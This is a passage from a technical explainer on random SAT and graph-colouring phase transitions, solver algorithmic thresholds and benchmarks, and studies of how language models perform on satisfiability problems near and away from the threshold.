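Random constraint puzzles, such as SAT and graph colouring on random networks, are the real candidates. In graph colouring, the difficulty parameter is the average number of connections per point. The share of colourable networks falls sharply as this average rises if there are three or more colours, but smoothly if there are only two. Mathematicians have not yet proved for every number of colours that the drop settles at a fixed value. Zakharov (2026) proved this for two related problems in *Threshold existence for random NAE-k-SAT and random hypergraph 2-colourability*. One is a version of SAT in which each clause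 must contain both a true and a false option. The other is to colour points with two colours so that no group on a given list has only one colour.

Sudoku and logic grid puzzles are also constraint satisfaction problems, but their generators normally guarantee a solution, so the solvable share stays at 100%. The work of solving them may still peak at some number of clues. If a generator filled Sudoku cells at random, some grids would have no solution, and their share would rise with the number of filled cells.

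Even with random 3-SAT, whether a test crosses the threshold depends on what the evaluator changes. Going from 60 to 100 clauses on 20 variables raises the density from 3 to 5 clauses per variable, which crosses the threshold. Doubling the original formula to 40 variables and 120 clauses keeps the density at 3, where nearly all large formulas have a solution and even a simple solver usually finds one with modest backtracking. If a model's accuracy collapses as formulas grow at this fixed density, the satisfiability threshold can't be the cause.

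## Why algorithms fail before solutions run out

Random formulas have solutions up to the satisfiability threshold, but solvers usually stop finding them earlier. In 4-SAT, where each clause has four options, solutions run out at a density of about 9.93. In a 2026 benchmark of five solvers, the best stopped finding them at about 9.8 and the worst at 8.1 or lower. An evaluator who sees a model fail at a density of 9 therefore needs to know whether every method struggles there or only some. Much of the research on this question looks at how the solutions are arranged.

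### How the solutions break apart

Call two solutions neighbours if they differ in only a few variables. At low densities, you can get from almost any solution to almost any other by moving between neighbours, so the solutions form one connected mass. At the clustering transition, they split into a huge number of separate clusters, and getting from one cluster to another means changing a sizeable share of all the variables at once. At the condensation transition, a few large clusters come to hold most of the solutions that remain. The last clusters disappear at the satisfiability threshold. Angelini, Avila-González and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic thresholds in combinatorial optimization depend on the time scaling*, collect the predicted densities:

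| Options per clause | Clustering | Condensation | Satisfiability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.86 | 3.86 | 4.267 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 9.547 | 9.931 |
| 5 | 19.16 | 20.80 | 21.117 |

The random subcube model is a toy version of this process that can be worked out by hand. It has N true-or-false variables and builds the clusters directly, without clauses. For each cluster, it freezes each variable with probability p, setting it to true or false at random. The cluster contains every assignment that agrees with the frozen values, so a cluster with 200 free variables holds 2^200 solutions. There are 2^((1 − α)N) clusters, so raising α reduces their number, much as adding clauses would.

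Suppose there are 1,000 variables and p is 0.8. Each variable of a cluster conflicts with a given assignment with probability 0.4, so the assignment belongs to the cluster with probability 0.6^1000, or about 2^−737. When α is 0.1, there are 2^900 clusters and each assignment belongs to about 2^163 of them, so the clusters overlap so heavily that they merge into one. Once α passes 0.263, an assignment belongs to fewer than one cluster on average, and the clusters separate.

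When α is 0.5, 2^500 clusters remain. Most have about 200 free variables, and together these hold 2^700 solutions. But about 2^430 clusters have 333 free variables, and these hold far more solutions, 2^763. These larger clusters run out when α reaches about 0.93. From then on, a few of the biggest surviving clusters hold most of the solutions, until the last cluster disappears at α = 1.

Frozen variables may explain why a solver fails while solutions still exist. In random SAT too, many variables in a cluster can be frozen, meaning that they have the same value in all of the cluster's solutions. A solver that sets variables one at a time has to get every one of these right. If it has a 99% chance of setting each of 500 frozen variables correctly, it succeeds about 0.7% of the time. Errors compound in the same way in a long Tower of Hanoi solution, but in random SAT the number of chances to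 go wrong depends on how the solutions are arranged.

### Why clustering does not stop every algorithm

Researchers first proposed the clustering transition as the limit for efficient algorithms, and later the condensation transition. Both proposals were wrong for small k. Angelini and colleagues tested simulated annealing, a general-purpose search that changes one random variable at a time. It accepts every change that doesn't increase the number of violated clauses, and accepts other changes less and less often as the run goes on. With enough time, it solved large 4-SAT formulas up to a density of about 9.67, well past both transitions.

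The likely reason is that the transitions describe typical solutions, while an algorithm only has to find one solution, which need not be typical. Gamarnik (2021), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, distinguishes weak clustering, which covers all but a tiny share of the solutions, from strong clustering, which covers every solution. Under weak clustering, an algorithm can still succeed by finding one of the remaining solutions.

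The binary perceptron is an extreme case. The task is to choose N weights, each +1 or −1, so that a list of random weighted sums all fall within an allowed range. For one version of the problem, mathematicians have proved that at every positive density of constraints, nearly every solution is isolated, meaning that no other solution is near it. Efficient algorithms still find solutions at low densities. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how. It proves that if a stable algorithm, one whose answers change only slightly when the problem changes slightly, almost always succeeds, then it almost never ends up at an isolated solution, so it must be finding the rare solutions that have others nearby.

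### The overlap gap property

*Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) calls clustering only a hypothetical explanation of why problems are hard, because nobody could turn it into a proof. A related condition, the overlap gap property, does lead to proofs. A problem has this property if any two of its good solutions are either close together (differing in at most ν₁ variables) or far apart (differing in at least ν₂, where ν₂ > ν₁), and some pairs are far apart.

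A short proof shows that this defeats stable algorithms. Start with a random formula and replace its clauses one at a time with new random clauses until none of the originals remain. Suppose that solutions of any two formulas in this sequence always differ in at most 100 variables or at least 300. Suppose also that solutions of the first and last formulas always differ in at least 300, which is plausible because the two formulas are unrelated. Now run an algorithm on each formula in turn, and suppose its answer changes by at most 50 variables at each step. If every answer were a solution, the number of variables that differ from the first answer would start at zero and end at 300 or more. Since that number changes by at most 50 at a time, it would have to fall between 100 and 300 at some point, where the two answers can't both be solutions. The algorithm must therefore fail on at least one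 of the formulas.

For random k-SAT, the version with pairs of solutions applies only at densities close to the satisfiability threshold. In a stronger version, which uses larger groups of solutions, no group can have all its members at a medium distance from one another. This version applies at much lower densities, which matters when k is large. Gamarnik gives the satisfiability threshold for large k as about 2^k ln 2 and the density at which known algorithms stall as about 2^k (ln k)/k. For k = 20, these formulas give roughly 727,000 and 157,000, so the best proven methods stall at less than a quarter of the density at which solutions run out.

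The property rules out several broad classes of algorithm in problems where it holds:

- Local algorithms, which set each variable by looking only at the clauses within a fixed distance of it.
- Low-degree polynomials, which calculate each variable's value by a polynomial in the input data. According to *Contested Cluster Selectors* (2026), Bresler and Huang proved that these fail on random k-SAT above a density within a constant factor of the best known algorithmic threshold.
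- Approximate message passing, in which variables repeatedly exchange estimates of their values.
- Monte Carlo searches such as simulated annealing, if the number of passes over the variables stays fixed as the problem grows.

*Hardness of Random Optimization Problems* (2020) adds some random-walk solvers to the list. Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, note that the result also covers graph neural networks with a fixed number of layers, or rounds of passing information along the links between variables and clauses. It no longer applies if the number of rounds grows with the size of the formula, and the same is true of Monte Carlo searches.

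Li and Schramm (2024) showed in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* that the overlap gap is unreliable evidence that a problem is hard for every efficient algorithm, though many researchers had come to treat it as such evidence. Their example is finding the shortest route between two points in a random network, which undergraduates learn to do with a fast algorithm. Near-shortest routes in such a network either coincide or share hardly any links, so the problem has the overlap gap property and a stable algorithm can't solve it reliably.

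Li and Schramm also found a fairly low-degree polynomial that solves the shortest-route problem with probability close to 1. This is consistent with the earlier proofs, which ruled out only algorithms with an extremely low failure rate. Later work, which Li and Schramm describe in a revised version, extended the proofs to algorithms with moderate success rates for many problems, but not for this one. *Ultrametric OGP* (2026) therefore still uses the property to prove limits on specific classes of algorithm, but treats its general meaning as undecided. An evaluator can use the property to explain why one kind of solver fails, but not to conclude that an instance is impossible for every solver.

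### How to measure an algorithmic threshold

Since the theory does not settle where a particular solver will stop, researchers measure its algorithmic threshold. The usual method borrows from finite-size scaling:

1. Choose several formula sizes, for example 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 variables.
2. At each size, generate a few hundred random formulas at each of a series of densities.
3. Run the solver with a time limit that follows a fixed rule, such as one proportional to the square of the number of variables.
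4. Plot the share of formulas it solves against the density, with one curve for each size.
5. Find the density at which the curves cross.

The crossing matters because it marks the density at which the curve becomes a vertical drop in the limit of very large formulas. As formulas grow, the solver does better below that density and worse above it, so the curve gets steeper. A single curve can't locate the drop, because the density at which a solver succeeds half the time may still shift as formulas grow.

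If the curves keep moving to lower densities as the formulas grow, the data give only an upper bound on the threshold. If the curves keep moving to higher densities, or cross only where success is close to zero, the data give a lower bound.

### Five solvers on the same formulas

Skenderi and colleagues applied this method in RandCSPBench, a public benchmark of random SAT and graph-colouring problems. The 4-SAT formulas have densities from 8 to 10 in steps of 0.1. The standard test set has 200 formulas for each combination of density and size, with sizes from 16 to 256 variables. Further sets go up to 16,384 variables.

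Three of the five SAT solvers are conventional. Focused Metropolis search picks a random violated clause, then a random variable in it, and flips the variable if this doesn't increase the number of violated clauses. Otherwise, in 4-SAT, it accepts the flip with a probability of 29% for one additional violated clause, 8.6% for two and so on. Simulated annealing follows a similar rule but chooses among all variables, so it wastes many attempts on parts of the formula that are already satisfied. Survey propagation passes estimates between clauses and variables, sets the variable whose estimates most strongly favor one value, and repeats.

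The other two are graph neural networks that the researchers trained on formulas with up to 256 variables. NeuroSAT produces an assignment after many rounds of passing information. QuerySAT also proposes trial assignments along the way and uses the errors in each one to improve the next.

| Solver | 3-SAT threshold | Share of 4.267 | 4-SAT threshold | Share of 9.931 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused Metropolis search | 4.2 | 98% | 9.8 | 99% |
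| Survey propagation | 4.2 | 98% | 9.7 | 98% |
| Simulated annealing | 4.1 | 96% | 9.5 | 96% |
| QuerySAT | 4.1 | 96% | 9.1 | 92% |
| NeuroSAT | 3.8 | 89% | at most 8.1 | at most 82% |

NeuroSAT's 4-SAT figure is only an upper bound, so the true gap may be larger. The neural solvers had lower thresholds and were also slower. On 4-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables and a density of 9.4, focused Metropolis search took an average of 3.8 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for NeuroSAT and 323 for QuerySAT.

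Part of the neural solvers' weakness comes from their training. They did well on 3-SAT with 256 variables, the largest size they had trained on, but noticeably worse with 1,024. Their thresholds therefore reflect the difficulty of both dense formulas and unfamiliar sizes. Survey propagation, by contrast, scored poorly on formulas with up to 256 variables because its equations assume that a formula has no short loops, which is approximately true only of large formulas. An evaluator who tested only small formulas would have badly underestimated it.

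The benchmark also reports the share of solvable formulas that each solver solved. For 4-SAT with up to 256 variables, focused Metropolis search solved 95%, simulated annealing 83%, QuerySAT 67% and NeuroSAT 48%. These scores are less reliable close to the satisfiability threshold, because a formula counted as solvable only if at least one of the tested algorithms had solved it. The calculation therefore left out any formulas that had solutions none of the algorithms found, so all the scores look somewhat too high. This probably favours focused Metropolis search, because extra-long runs of it produced most of the known solutions.

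### Why 3-SAT is a weaker test

On 3-SAT, four of the five solvers have thresholds of 4.1 or 4.2. The test densities are 0.1 apart, so the benchmark can barely distinguish these solvers. On 4-SAT, the same four range from 9.1 to 9.8. Skenderi and colleagues point out that earlier studies of neural solvers mostly used 3-SAT and three-colour problems, which made neural solvers look closer to conventional ones than they are.

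In 3-SAT, clustering and condensation happen at the same density and the clusters of solutions separate gradually, whereas in 4-SAT the clusters are already far apart when they first appear. Angelini and colleagues showed the effect of this difference by testing a greedy version of simulated annealing that never accepts a harmful change. On 3-SAT it worked up to a density of about 4.04, beyond the clustering transition at 3.86 and not far behind the best solvers. On 4-SAT it worked only up to about 8.83, below the clustering transition at 9.38. A good score on a test is weak evidence of a sophisticated method if a greedy search also does well on it.

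The ranking of solvers can also change from one problem to another. QuerySAT was clearly the better neural solver on SAT. When the task is to colour a network with five colours, solutions run out at about 13.7 connections per point. QuerySAT reached at most 10, a neural solver designed for colouring reached at most 11.4, and focused Metropolis search reached 13.0. Some of QuerySAT's weakness on colouring may come from the implementation, which was new because the original code did not work on those problems.

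### How running time moves the threshold

An algorithmic threshold also depends on how much more time the solver gets as the formulas grow. Angelini and colleagues measured this by running the same solvers under different time limits. A formula ten times as large gets 100 times as much computing time under a quadratic limit and 1,000 times as much under a cubic one.

| Solver and time limit | 3-SAT threshold | 4-SAT threshold |
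|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing, quadratic | 4.03 to 4.05 | 9.15 to 9.4 |
| Simulated annealing, cubic | 4.11 | 9.67 |
| Simulated annealing, quartic | not measured | 9.65 |
| Focused Metropolis search, linear | 4.2 | 9.62 |
| Focused Metropolis search, quadratic | 4.22 | 9.7 |

The ranges for simulated annealing reflect different multiples of the same quadratic limit. RandCSPBench used a much larger multiple, which probably explains its slightly higher figure of 9.5.

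Extra time helped simulated annealing only up to a point. The difference between its results with cubic and quartic time limits is within the margin of error. In separate runs on formulas with 100,000 variables, Angelini and colleagues estimated how the time needed grows with the number of variables, N, at the highest density simulated annealing can handle. It grows roughly as N^3.4 for 3-SAT and N^3.7 for 4-SAT, both slower than a quartic limit. Beyond this density, the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of N, so raising the limit to a higher power would not help.

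Angelini and colleagues suspect that much of the extra time goes into finding a way through large flat regions, where most changes neither help nor hurt. The greedy search can't climb over any barrier, yet it still finds solutions at densities where simulated annealing needs quadratic time, which supports this explanation. Focused Metropolis search may do better because it concentrates on violated clauses, which makes the few useful directions easier to find.

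When simulated annealing was limited to 65,536 passes over the variables, its success curves for different formula sizes did not cross. They moved to lower densities as the formulas grew, because a number of passes that is enough for a small formula may not be enough for a large one. NeuroSAT also needed more rounds on larger formulas to maintain its performance. An evaluator who gives a reasoning model the same output budget at every size should expect success to fall in a similar way as the size grows, even if the density stays constant and the model's method is sound.

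### XORSAT: shattered solutions and a fast algorithm

Random XORSAT shows most clearly how much depends on the algorithm. It resembles random SAT, but each condition is an equation that fixes whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even. If true is 1 and false is 0, a condition on three variables might be x + y + z = 1, where sums count only as odd (1) or even (0). Take these three equations:

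1. x + y + z = 1
2. x + y + w = 0
3. x + z + w = 0

Adding the first two equations cancels x and y and leaves z + w = 1. Putting this into the third gives x = 1, and the first then gives y = z. This leaves two solutions, one with x and w true and the other with x, y and z true. They differ in three of the four variables, so a search that changes one variable at a time can't get from one to the other without passing through assignments that break at least one equation. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations to remove variables, finds both solutions without searching.

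The same thing happens in large random instances. For equations with three variables each, *Introduction to Phase Transitions in Random Optimization Problems* (2007) puts the clustering transition at about 0.818 equations per variable and the satisfiability threshold at about 0.918. In *The set of solutions of random XORSAT formulae* (2011), Ibrahimi, Kanoria and colleagues proved that the solutions between these densities form exponentially many clusters, each far from the others. Yet a solvable system with 1,000 variables and 900 equations still has at least 2^100 solutions.

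Many solvers do badly on random XORSAT. *Solving satisfiability problems by fluctuations* reports that local search behaves on XORSAT much as it does on SAT. *Limits of Sequential Local Algorithms on the Random k-XORSAT Problem* (Yung, 2024) uses the overlap gap property to prove that a class of algorithms that set variables one by one from local information fails at every density above the clustering transition. The proof covers simple rules when each equation has at least nine variables, and more powerful message-passing rules when each equation has at least thirteen. Yung also cites earlier work reporting that random XORSAT is extremely difficult for general-purpose SAT solvers.

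Gaussian elimination takes at most about N³ steps for N variables, at any density. For 1,000 variables, that is a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The overlap gap argument does not apply to this method because it is not stable. Changing the right-hand side of one equation can change a large share of the variables in the answer, so the answer can jump across the gap. Clustering may still matter under a strict time limit. Ibrahimi and colleagues found solutions in time proportional to N below the clustering transition, but knew of no algorithm that was equally fast above it.

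Researchers long treated XORSAT as an oddity because of its algebra, so Li and Schramm looked for a counterexample without that structure. The algebra matters in practice to an evaluator because it can be hidden. Each equation on three variables rules out four of the eight combinations, so it can be rewritten as four ordinary 3-SAT clauses. A system with 0.9 equations per variable becomes a formula with a density of 3.6 clauses per variable. All five solvers in RandCSPBench can handle random 3-SAT at that density, but a local search that treats these clauses as ordinary ones will struggle. The difficulty depends on the density, the ensemble, and whether the solver recognises the equations. *XORSAT*, a paper about a solver of the same name, gives an example from a standard set of non-random parity puzzles. The solver, built for such equations, took 2.9 seconds on a puzzle that had taken an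 older program 2,845 seconds.

An algorithmic threshold therefore depends on the algorithm, the ensemble and the time limit. If a model fails on large 4-SAT formulas with a density of 9, focused Metropolis search can still solve nearly all of them. All five solvers in the benchmark fail on large formulas with densities between about 9.8 and 9.93. That is better evidence of real difficulty, although another method might still succeed, as Gaussian elimination does on XORSAT. Small formulas are easy for a computer at any density. With 20 variables, a program can check all 1,048,576 possible assignments.

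## Whether language models fail where classical solvers struggle

Random formulas near the satisfiability threshold are the hardest for conventional solvers. If language models fail on the same formulas, a cliff may reflect the difficulty of the instances more than the limits of the model. Studies since 2024 seem to conflict, with some finding a dip in accuracy near the threshold and others finding none. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how large the formulas were, how many had solutions, and what counted as a correct answer.

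### A dip near the threshold

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Large Language Models Reason?* that GPT-4 followed the easy-hard-easy pattern. Its accuracy was high at low clause densities, fell to about 10% near the threshold and recovered at high densities. Other models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, declined without recovering.

The same group repeated the experiment on newer models in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025), using about 5,000 random 3-SAT formulas with at most ten variables and densities from 1 to 11. In one version, the model saw each formula as lists of numbers. In the other, each clause became a diner who liked or disliked each of three foods, and the model had to choose an order that met at least one of every diner's wishes. In the main test, the model had to give an order that worked, or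 empty lists if none existed.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 all fell to about 10% accuracy in the hard region and did better in the easy regions on either side. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the main comparison, did better in the hard region than the others did in the easy ones. Hazra and colleagues concluded that the inherent hardness of the problems explains these declines better than size or depth alone, and that R1 shows signs of having learned to reason.

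### Few variables and few solutions

All of these formulas are easy for a computer. Ten variables allow only 1,024 assignments, and a backtracking solver rejects most of them after a few choices. The "hard region" was named for the difficulty of much larger formulas, so something other than solver effort may be causing the dip.

One candidate is the number of solutions. With ten variables and m clauses, the average is 1,024 × (7/8)^m:

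| Clause density | Clauses | Average number of solutions | Average share of assignments that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 269 | 26% |
| 2 | 20 | 71 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 30 | 19 | 1.8% |
| 4.3 | 43 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 80 | 0.02 | 0.002% |

A program that tried 20 random assignments and answered "unsatisfiable" if none worked would do no reasoning, yet its accuracy would fall and recover much as GPT-4's did. At a density of 1 it would nearly always succeed. At a density of 3, where most formulas still have a solution, it would find one at most 31% of the time. At a density of 8 it would be right at least 97% of the time, because hardly any formula has a solution.

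The data fit this explanation fairly well. Among formulas that had solutions, every model except R1 did better when a larger share of assignments worked, in both the easy and hard regions. The regions are also only a rough guide to how scarce solutions are in formulas this small. In the 2024 study, up to about 40% of all assignments satisfied some of the formulas in the hard region. *SATURN* (2025), a project that trains models on satisfiability problems, argues that solver-like transitions are hardly visible in language models. It drops the threshold and grades formulas by the expected number of solutions instead.

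Near the threshold, about half the formulas have no solution, so a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would score about 50%. The models scored 10%, so they must usually have proposed assignments that did not work. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the recovery at high densities may come from a superficial cue, since long formulas are usually unsatisfiable and a model can learn to associate length with that answer.

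R1's accuracy, by contrast, was about the same whether many or few assignments satisfied the formula, so lucky guesses can't account for its score. Its written working often followed a backtracking search, and it made most of its mistakes in carrying out that search. For example, it would consider only 47 of 48 clauses, treat a variable as still set after undoing the choice that had set it, or stop before trying every branch.

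These lapses suggest how instance hardness could cause a model to fail. A formula with more dead ends needs a longer search, which gives the model more chances to make an error. But this applies only to a model that searches roughly as a solver does, and even R1 did so only in part. A solver's work falls again at high densities, whereas R1 kept writing long responses there because it tried several approaches before concluding that a formula had no solution. R1 could also write up to 32,000 tokens of working, while the other models were limited to 8,000 to 16,000, which may partly explain its lead.

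### When a model answers "satisfiable" every time

In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) looked for the same pattern in larger formulas. They generated 320 formulas with 75 variables at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5. Twelve models had to classify each formula as satisfiable or unsatisfiable, give an assignment if it was satisfiable, and report the number of choices and dead ends in their search.

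The solver's work peaked clearly near the threshold, but the models' reported choices showed no clear peak. Most models kept answering "satisfiable" at densities where almost no formula was satisfiable. Their accuracy fell from close to 100% at a density of 3.5 to close to zero at 5.0 and above because the correct answer changed, not because the models behaved differently.

Only GPT-5's answers tracked the true share of satisfiable formulas even roughly. It classified fewer formulas as satisfiable as the density rose, but the decline started too late and was too gradual. OpenAI's o1 classified formulas as unsatisfiable more often than other models did, which raised its score at high densities and lowered it at low ones.

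Label imbalance can also hide a cliff. Suppose that 95% of the formulas in a test are satisfiable, and that a model can't solve any with 30 or more variables, so it answers "satisfiable" to all of those. Its accuracy on them would still be 95%. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. On one family of satisfiable formulas with 200 clauses, Llama 3.3 70B gave the right verdict 98.3% of the time, but none of the assignments it produced satisfied the formula.

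Averaging accuracy over satisfiable and unsatisfiable puzzles can also hide the problem. In *SATBench* (2025), which turns formulas into short stories, o4-mini had an overall accuracy of 89.4%, but it scored only 65.0% on the unsatisfiable puzzles with the most clauses, where random guessing would score 50%.

### Pairs that differ in one clause

Zhang and colleagues built matched pairs of formulas to remove the imbalance. They started with an unsatisfiable formula and made one small edit, such as changing "x is true" to "x is false" in a single clause. If that did not produce a satisfiable formula, they tried replacing a variable in a clause or deleting a clause. The two formulas in a pair have almost the same length and density, so a model cannot use either property to identify the satisfiable one.

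The model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both formulas correctly. Zhang and colleagues use the term accurate differentiation rate (ADR) for the share of pairs it gets right. A model that always answers "satisfiable" has 50% accuracy on these pairs but an ADR of zero.

The accuracy on each half determines the possible range of the ADR. If a model is right on 100% of the satisfiable formulas and 60% of the unsatisfiable ones, its ordinary accuracy is 80% but its ADR is 60%. In general, the ADR can't exceed the lower of the accuracies on the two halves. It also can't be less than their sum minus 100%, because each wrong answer affects only one pair.

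An ADR above zero doesn't prove ability, because a model that tosses a coin for each formula gets both right a quarter of the time, for an ADR of 0.25. Zhang and colleagues report that most non-reasoning models scored below 0.2 on formulas with 25 or more variables, which is no better than guessing.

GPT-5 scored 0.79 at 25 variables, well above the guessing level. At 50 variables it scored 0.35, but only about 20% of its runs finished before they timed out, and the researchers left this figure off their graph. The score must exclude the unfinished runs, because a model that finishes a fifth of its runs can't get both answers right on more than a fifth of all pairs. There were 70 pairs at each size, so the 0.35 is based on at most 14 pairs. Five successes in 14 would be compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 65%, a range that includes the guessing level.

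The fall from 0.79 to 0.35 is therefore weak evidence about GPT-5's reasoning at 50 variables and better evidence about the setup, in which GPT-5 usually failed to answer in time. A longer time limit might raise or lower the score, because the runs that finished were probably not typical. If GPT-5 finished mainly the easier formulas, 0.35 would be too high an estimate of its ability.

The pairs show how performance changes with size, but the choice of formulas also keeps them from testing whether it dips at the threshold. Zhang and colleagues generated formulas at densities from 3.5 to 4.0 and kept only those with no solution. Formulas without a solution are rare at these densities when there are many variables, so the ones they kept may differ from typical formulas in other ways.

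### Similar density, different solver effort

In random formulas, solver effort changes along with density, prompt length and the share of formulas that have solutions. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, uses Tseitin formulas to separate solver effort from most of these factors.

The construction starts with a network of points and links. Each link is a variable that can be true or false. Each point is labeled odd or even, and the number of true links touching it must match its label. Every link touches two points, so adding up the true links at all the points counts each one twice and gives an even total. If an odd number of points are labeled odd, the rules require an odd total, so no assignment can satisfy them all.

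In a small example, a triangle has links a, b and c, each either true or false. Suppose exactly one of a and b must be true, b must match c, and c must match a. The last two rules make all three links equal, so the first cannot hold.

Like an XORSAT equation, a rule about three links becomes four ordinary clauses. Verma builds two kinds of network from such rules:

- An expander is a random network in which every point has three links and any large group of points has many links to the rest. With 16 points it gives 24 variables and 64 clauses, a density of 2.67.
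- A ladder has two parallel rows of points joined by rungs. With 16 points it gives 22 variables and 56 clauses, a density of 2.55. It has slightly fewer clauses because the four corner points have only two links.

The two formulas look similar, but the ladder is much easier for solvers. A solver can work along it from one end, and because only two links ever connect the finished part to the rest, it has to store only whether those two must match or differ. In an expander, many links connect any large finished part to the rest, and the solver has to store a rule about all of them. Writing "an odd number of these links are true" takes two clauses for two links but 512 for ten.

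Verma measured the effort by counting conflicts, dead ends where the solver has to undo a choice. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose averaged 51 times as many conflicts on expanders as on ladders. The expanders were also harder for five other solvers.

The language models saw smaller formulas, with 12 to 30 variables, and had to say only whether each was satisfiable. There were 60 formulas of each kind:

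| Formulas | Median solver conflicts at about 24 variables | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander | 113 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder | 33 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 11 | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Random, satisfiable | 2.5 | 92% | 100% | 38% |

If solver effort predicted failure, all three models should have done better on ladders. Llama 3.3 did better by 20 percentage points and Mistral by 17, but Llama 4 did worse by 32. The average gap was 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. The unsatisfiable random formulas also count against the prediction. They took Glucose the least effort of the three unsatisfiable kinds, but Llama 4 and Mistral got almost all of them wrong.

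Verma's result is good evidence that these three models did not find formulas difficult for the same reasons as a solver. But the ladders and expanders were all unsatisfiable, so a model's score on them is how often it said "unsatisfiable". A gap between the two scores could reflect a different tendency to give that answer rather than a difference in ability. Changing the rule at one point from odd to even would make any of these formulas satisfiable and provide a matched pair, but Verma did not test such pairs.

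The difference in solver effort was also modest at the sizes tested. Up to 24 variables, expanders caused only three to four times as many conflicts as ladders, and the 51-fold gap appears only at about 60 variables. A model's performance might still track solver effort on larger formulas, but the model would have to solve enough of them for a meaningful comparison.

The three models in the table are not reasoning models. Verma also tried gpt-oss-120b, but it gave no usable verdict on 78% of the formulas. The token use of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model, provides some evidence. With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, it used a median of 8,385 tokens on expanders and 9,998 on ladders, even though expanders take solvers more effort. With twice the budget and larger formulas, it used slightly more on expanders, but the difference could have been due to chance.

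Nemotron reached the limit of its smaller budget on all 28 unsatisfiable random formulas for which it gave a verdict. These formulas have six clauses per variable, more than twice as many as the expanders. The amount of text may matter more than the number of dead ends in the search for a model that rereads every clause.

By contrast, Jiang and Cai (2026) found in *Beyond Clause Count* that Tseitin formulas with the same number of clauses could differ substantially in difficulty for language models when built on different networks. However, Verma points out that these formulas also differed in number of variables, clause length and prompt length. The result shows that clause count is a poor measure of difficulty, but it doesn't show that solver effort is a good one. Jiang and Cai, too, found that overall accuracy often hid a strong bias towards one answer.

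### Renaming the variables

Renaming a formula's variables and shuffling its clauses does not change its solutions or the length of its shortest proof of unsatisfiability. If a model's performance changes a great deal when this is done, the model must be responding to how the formula is written.

Verma tested this on pigeonhole formulas, which encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes with no two sharing. This is impossible, but standard solvers need exponentially long proofs to show it. With seven holes, the formula has 56 variables, and the solver Glucose went through 7,100 conflicts on it.

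For each number of holes from three to seven, Verma took the standard version and made 15 disguised copies by renaming the variables and shuffling the text. Llama 3.3 answered all five standard versions correctly, but its average accuracy fell to about 7% on the disguised copies.

The most likely explanation is that Llama 3.3 recognised a textbook formula and recalled the answer. It also wrongly called 19% of satisfiable formulas that resembled pigeonhole problems "unsatisfiable", compared with 2% of random formulas of the same size and density. Llama 4 answered almost all the pigeonhole formulas wrongly in either form, so its accuracy could not fall much. The experiment shows that a model can score perfectly on formulas that are very hard for solvers without having solved them, but five base formulas and two models are too few to show how often models recognise formulas in this way.

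Other changes to the presentation also matter, although a solver would be given the same formula each time. Es-sebbani and colleagues found that shuffling the clauses significantly lowered accuracy on all but one of the families they tested, and significantly raised it on that one. Putting the clauses into fixed sentence patterns about teams, door locks or room lights gave similar results. When a language model rewrote each clause as a paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story, accuracy fell by about 25 points.

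### Formulas that are easy for every solver

Es-sebbani and colleagues used 2-SAT, the version of the satisfiability problem with two options per clause, which can be solved in linear time. If cliffs occurred mainly because problems become hard for classical solvers, models should have little trouble with 2-SAT.

One family contains a contradiction in the form of a loop. The clause "a is false, or b is true" means "if a is true, then b is true", so a series of such clauses can form a chain of implications. One chain leads from "x is true" to "x is false", and another leads back, so x can be neither true nor false. The model has to follow both chains and answer "unsatisfiable".

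The other family always has solutions. Some variables are free, and each of the others must copy a free variable or take the opposite value. A solver can set the free variables however it likes and fill in the rest without ever meeting a dead end. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B, one of the best of the seven models:

| Clauses | Loop: correct verdict | Copies: correct verdict | Copies: working assignment |
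|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 83% |
| 15 | 93% | 100% | 47% |
| 20 | 93% | 100% | 50% |
| 50 | 57% | 100% | 8% |

On the second family, the verdicts are correct at every size, but the accuracy of the assignments falls steeply as size increases. Each cell covers ten formulas in six wordings, so small differences, such as 47% versus 50%, mean little.

This family also helps separate how rare solutions are from how hard they are to find. Each copied variable takes two clauses, and a random assignment gives it the right value half the time. With 10 clauses, one assignment in 32 works, and with 50 clauses, about one in 34 million. Solutions remain easy to construct, but a model that guesses will fail as the formula grows, and so will one that makes small errors while copying.

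A constant rate of copying errors would not fully explain the fall. A formula with ten clauses has five copied variables and one with 50 clauses has 25, so at a constant error rate, 83% success at the smaller size would imply about 40% at the larger one, but GPT-OSS solved only 8%. This is consistent with its errors becoming more frequent as the formula grew, as models' errors did on other repetitive tasks, although some of the failures may be assignments the model never properly tried to work out.

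The loops caused a cliff in some models. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning fell from 83% with ten clauses to 3% with 50, while Qwen3-Next-80B still scored 77% with 100. A larger variant, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, collapsed with even fewer clauses, but it often ran past the output limit, and the researchers counted those answers as wrong. Since 2-SAT is easy for every competent solver at these sizes, instance hardness can't explain these failures.

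### Results for newer models

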